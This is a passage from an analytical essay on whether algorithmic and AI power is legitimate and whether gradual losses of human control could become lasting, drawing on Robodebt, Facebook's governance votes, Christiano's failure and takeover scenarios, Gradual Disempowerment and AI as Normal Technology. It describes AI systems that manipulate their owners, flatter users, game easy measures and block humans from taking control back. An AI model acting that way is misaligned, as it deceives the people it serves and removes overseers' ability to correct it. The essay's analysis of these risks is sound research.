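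Online copyright shows how that trail can break. Governments made platforms liable for pirated material unless they removed it quickly. Platforms built software to do this and, to be safe, removed too much. The legislators had authority and the platforms were carrying out their law, but Lazar argues that in practice the platforms rewrote it without authorisation.

### Three test cases

| Case | Are the ends good? | Is the procedure fair? | Does the operator have the right to decide? |
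|---|---|---|---|
| A benevolent company runs the only feed | Yes | Only as long as the owner wants it to be | No |
| Parliament passes a harsh tax rule, and software applies it | Doubtful | Yes, if notice and appeals work | Yes |
| A public agency uses a private vendor's score | Possibly | Depends on what the agency can disclose | The agency does, but the vendor doesn't |

Suppose the company with the only feed shows people what they would approve of on reflection, and its users are delighted. The feed passes the endorsement test, but the users are still in the position of the slave with the kind master, because the owner could sell the company tomorrow. Twitter's users learned how much a change of owner can matter when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Rules that the owner can't change alone, and that users or a regulator can enforce, would remove much of the domination without breaking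 up the company or changing what the feed shows.

A rule can reduce agency even when the people who made it had the right to do so. Suppose parliament openly votes to cancel a tax credit for anyone who files a day late, and software applies the rule exactly. A woman who misses the deadline because her child is in hospital can reasonably call the rule cruel, and by the endorsement test it reduces her agency, but she can't say that nobody had the right to make it. Her complaint is a matter for an election campaign. The Dutch childcare law was similar, but officials also withheld files and reasons, which made the procedure unfair as well.

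In the last case, a housing department buys a score that predicts which applicants will fall behind on rent. The law lets the department allocate homes, but it doesn't let the vendor decide how many reliable tenants the department should turn away to avoid one who doesn't pay. Somebody at the vendor may have decided this anyway when choosing a cut-off. Lazar makes a similar point about COMPAS, the software used in Eric Loomis's sentencing. People once had to go through legislatures and courts to influence decisions about defendants in many jurisdictions, but the head of one company can now do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another. The housing department could fix much of this problem by setting the trade-off itself, in public, and asking the vendor only to carry it out.

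The conclusion that much of this power lacks legitimacy is therefore well supported for dominant platforms and for vendors that make public decisions by default. It goes too far for services that people can easily leave, and for public systems whose rules legislators know about and can change. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which fits these cases better than a yes or no.

### Attempts to ask the public

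From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its governing documents, and promised to be bound by the result if more than 30% of active users took part. In 2012 it proposed ending this system and put the proposal to a vote. About 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the change. But Facebook had around a billion users, so a binding result needed some 300 million votes, and the company went ahead. The low turnout is little evidence that users approved, since many probably never heard about the vote.

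Facebook, now Meta, has since tried consulting smaller groups more carefully. For its Community Forums, run with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it recruits a cross-section of people, who read briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the same survey before and after. In the first large forum, in 2022, more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. In another, in 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots. Majorities accepted that a chatbot could draw on a user's past conversations if it told the user. These forums provide much better evidence of considered opinion than a click does. However, Meta picked the topics and kept the final decision, and neither forum covered what the Facebook or Instagram feed should maximise.

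Anthropic went a step further in 2023 and trained a model on the answers, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI assistant. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself, but the public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. In tests, the model trained on the public's version was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias. This suggests that public input needn't make a model worse, but the company still decided how much of it to use. Anthropic kept its own principles and added one, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for Claude 3 in 2024. The participants were also all American, although Claude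 has users in other countries.

The social network Bluesky lets users choose how the posts they see are ranked. Since 2023 it has let outside developers build feeds, and users can pick from tens of thousands of them or write their own. This reduces the company's power, because a user who dislikes one ranking can switch without losing her friends. But users who never change the settings still get the company's defaults, and nobody gains a say over other people's feeds.

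Surveys cover far more people but require much less of them. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center poll of about 5,000 American adults, roughly six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but about seven in ten thought AI should play at least a small role in looking for fraud in benefit claims. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% two years earlier.

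An agency could cite the American figure in support of almost any fraud detection system, including one like Robodebt. Respondents approved of the goal of detecting fraud, but nobody asked them whether the software should average a claimant's income over the year, or who should have to prove that a debt was real.

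## Whether small losses add up to a lasting one

Australia could undo most of the financial harm from Robodebt because lawyers could show that averaging income was unlawful, the department had the records to work out refunds, and the government had the money to pay them. A loss of control is *lasting* rather than *reversible* if it also removes the skills, records, money or votes that would give people a realistic way to take control back.

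*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies a similar distinction to humanity as a whole. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Widespread delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may still have the right to decide, an alternative to the software, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

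Suppose a welfare agency with 500 caseworkers automates its decisions and stops replacing the 15% who leave each year. If the software fails, each remaining caseworker can train two recruits a year, who can then train others.

| Years since automation | Caseworkers left | Years needed to get back to 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425 | 1 |
| 10 | 98 | 2 |
| 20 | 19 | 3 |
| After the last one leaves | 0 | The agency can't do it alone |

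In this example, the agency could lose 96% of its skilled staff and still recover in three years. Small losses add up slowly until the last few people leave. By paying 20 caseworkers to keep deciding cases by hand, the agency would still be able to recover fully in three years.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions would fail to recover long before that, because nobody would fund the recovery. Each crisis takes staff and money from long-term work, and rebuilding lost expertise must compete for funds with software that looks more efficient. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can contest decisions and budgets give weight to long-term effects. These dates come from assumed equations, not data on real institutions, so they are not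 a forecast. Sahoo proposes a deliberately inefficient remedy that would protect budgets for long-term work and require people to deliberate on major decisions even when software is faster.

### Getting better at what is easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes one way that losses could accumulate. Trial and error works well for goals that are quick to measure. A campaign can test many messages to see which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly check whether his answer is right.

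Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through far more strategies than people can. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarises the result as uneven progress, in which society pursues easily measured goals well past the point where they match what people want.

A police force might use software to reduce complaints. At first the software might send officers out faster. Later it might make the complaint form harder to complete, because that reduces complaints further. In Christiano's scenario, people notice such problems for a while and improve the measures or ban particular abuses. Eventually the systems become too complex for people to repair without more software, which also optimizes for something easy to measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all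 agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they really do get richer for a time.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people might then be unable to go back, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the automated systems doing almost all of it could stop them.

The start of this scenario is well supported. Facebook hesitated to fix a formula that rewarded outrage when the fix lowered the company's own measure, though it eventually changed some weights. Christiano's conclusion depends on such repairs becoming harder faster than people get better at making them, which the essay doesn't establish. Software can also make some goals easier to measure. Letting people describe in ordinary language what they want from a feed gives better evidence than only counting their clicks. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate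 lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems, so people living through them would find it hard to tell whether the process had begun.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer an explanation of why people's ability to make repairs might weaken. No AI system has to seek power for their argument to work. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
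2. AI that can do people's work reduces this need, and so weakens their influence.
3. Competition penalises firms and countries that keep people in roles that AI could fill more cheaply.
4. Lost influence in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others. A firm that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for rules that suit it, and on media that defend those rules.
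5. If all three systems drift away from human interests together, people may become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even to meet their basic needs.

Some of the evidence that governments serve people because they need them comes from *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens. Rulers who don't depend on taxpayers often give citizens less say. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So a state that needs its citizens' taxes less can still answer to them if its institutions were already strong. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs people.

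*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions now serve people well enough for corrections to work, although people may already be poor at recognising when institutions serve them badly. The Dutch childcare debts took years to stop, which supports this objection. The objection implies that people have less influence to lose than the argument assumes, but they could still lose what they have.

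AI's effect on the need for people depends on whether it does part of a job or all of it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. This is good evidence that a profession can grow while it adopts AI, but weak evidence about systems that could do everything a radiologist does.

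The effect of competition depends on who can set common rules. Suppose one insurer pays doctors to check every denial, which adds £8 to a £100 premium, while its rival leaves denials to software. Customers who compare only prices will choose the rival. A law requiring both insurers to have doctors check denials would remove the disadvantage. The EU's rule that a human must decide whether to close a gig worker's account similarly applies to every platform. Countries have a harder problem, because no government above them can make them all keep people involved in decisions, and a country that fears losing a war has a strong reason to leave people out.

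A loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state all at once is the hardest part to test. Meta's size gave it a strong position in negotiating the settlement over teenagers' accounts, but the settlement shows that states can still make a very large firm change its product. Human influence over all three could weaken together later.

### The case for continuity

The strongest case against this kind of forecast is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades while people and organisations stay in control.

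Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, sets out the reasoning. A new capability has to become a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, so each stage gives people a chance to shape the result. Institutions can also be very slow to adapt. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not replacing it are enormous. On this view, a hospital, a regulator or a union can refuse to let software take over a particular task, or reverse the handover, however capable the software becomes.

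Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen without effort. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say that institutions provide stability but need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* separates their argument about jobs, which depends on slow adoption, from their argument about misuse, which depends on resilience. A resilient society has many separate defences instead of relying on control of a single choke point. The same approach would help with reversibility, since an agency with trained staff, paper records and a second supplier can drop a system more easily than one that depends on a single vendor.

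*AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects could be gradual at first and AI could still differ from past technologies. This is right, and slow adoption is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but the main disagreement is whether they will still have any leverage by then. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on limits outside the software, such as managers, regulators and laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect those limits to weaken as institutions need people less.

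Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, Christiano's scenario is less likely, because it relies partly on software that manipulates consumers and citizens. The recent experiments on political persuasion don't settle whether the prediction is right, because they measured changes in opinion, and changing one's mind about a candidate isn't necessarily against one's interests.

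Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI. He argues that even then, no laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss treat people as onlookers. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, find others who agree and organise. Jedlička cites the textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find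 it easier to organise than earlier workers did.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The EU protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls more tightly how firms deploy AI. Countries are therefore more likely to reach different outcomes, some of which people might reverse, than to slide together into disempowerment. Serious disruption could even come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, before AI can do it.

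These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance doesn't always succeed. The Luddites had little lasting effect. The Hollywood writers had leverage because studios needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. If they are right, resistance will work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who are resisting. Jedlička's own account of *lock-in* also suggests that delay makes change harder. Early choices can become difficult to reverse because everyone builds around them, as happened when Britain settled on a standard railway gauge in 1846.

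Another reply is historical. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues place AI models in a line of inventions, such as writing and print, that let people use information others have gathered. Markets and bureaucracies do this too, and they have long served goals that few of the people affected would endorse. Cotton mills, for example, employed small children to maximise output. In 1833 Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills and appointed inspectors, although hardly any mill workers could vote. Some of the reformers acted from conscience, which is evidence that institutions can help people whose votes or cooperation they don't need.

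But the reformers could walk through a mill and see what was wrong, and the inspectors were people Parliament could question. A society that needed software to find the fault, write the new rule and check that firms obeyed it would have a harder job. Past reforms show that people can bring institutions with the wrong goals under control, but those reforms all took place in societies that ran on human labour and judgement.

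### Who loses control

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about humanity as a whole losing control, but for now one group's loss is often another's gain. Uber drivers who can no longer work out their pay have lost some control to Uber. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always someone's control over something in particular. A courier may have no control over which orders an app sends him but still have control over his working life, because he can take another job.

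They also list what a person or group needs to be in control. It must be able to set its goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of finding out what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it, as well as enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The goals of the parts must also fit those of the whole. This helps to locate different failures:

- *Individuals* often can't find out what is happening. A rejected job applicant who doesn't know that software scored her can't correct its mistake.
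- *Publics* can usually set a goal through an election, but may be unable to intervene if the agency no longer has anyone who could do the work another way.
- *Operators* can lose control of the results while keeping control of the software. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days, but it hadn't meant to release a flatterer.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, if a city's payroll software fails and nobody remembers how to pay staff by hand, the city can't pay its nurses.

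Operators may not keep benefiting from their systems. In *What failure looks like*, investors own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said he thought the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. An owner who doesn't understand a business can still give orders, but can't tell whether anyone has carried them out. Until operators reach that point, those who profit from a system have a reason to oppose reversing it, so the public may lose the ability to reverse it long before the operators do.

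### What would count as evidence

| Indicator | Evidence of a lasting loss | Evidence of a reversible one |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal of failed systems | Known failures continue for longer each time | Courts and governments end them sooner |
| Retained human skill | Nobody can do the work or check it | Staff regularly do some cases by hand |
| Cost of exit | Leaving costs more each year | Users and agencies can switch suppliers quickly |
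| Share of decisions delegated | It rises, and people can't take decisions back | It rises, but people do take some back |

The evidence so far on whether these losses can be reversed is mildly reassuring. The Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone about five years after the first legal warning, and the Dutch court changed its position more than two and a half years after Sandra Palmen's advice. Both systems ended, though the delays did great harm. However, journalists and lawyers uncovered these failures, and people can't reverse a failure that nobody notices. A system's effects may also last after it is switched off, as when X users kept following accounts that the platform's algorithm had led them to.

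Employment figures are a poor measure of retained skill, because a radiologist can keep her job while slowly losing the ability to read a scan unaided. A hospital could test for this by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without software every year and comparing the results. An agency could test how hard it would be to give up a vendor's system by running one office without it for a week. How hard it is to leave social media can depend mostly on other people, as it did for the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok.

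The share of decisions delegated is the easiest of the four to misread. A firm that delegates 90% of its decisions but could take them back within a week is safer than one that delegates 20% and no longer has anyone who could make them. The share can also mislead in personal use, because some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written, but others may have got what they wanted.

AI companies now have figures on how much of their own research AI does. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and development, proposed by researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, and elsewhere. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. An AI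 company is also likely to adopt AI much faster than a welfare office. But the figure matters for the continuity view because AI could improve itself through this work, and recursive self-improvement is the exception that Narayanan allows. The estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic's staff could still do that work without Claude, or how long they would need to take it back.
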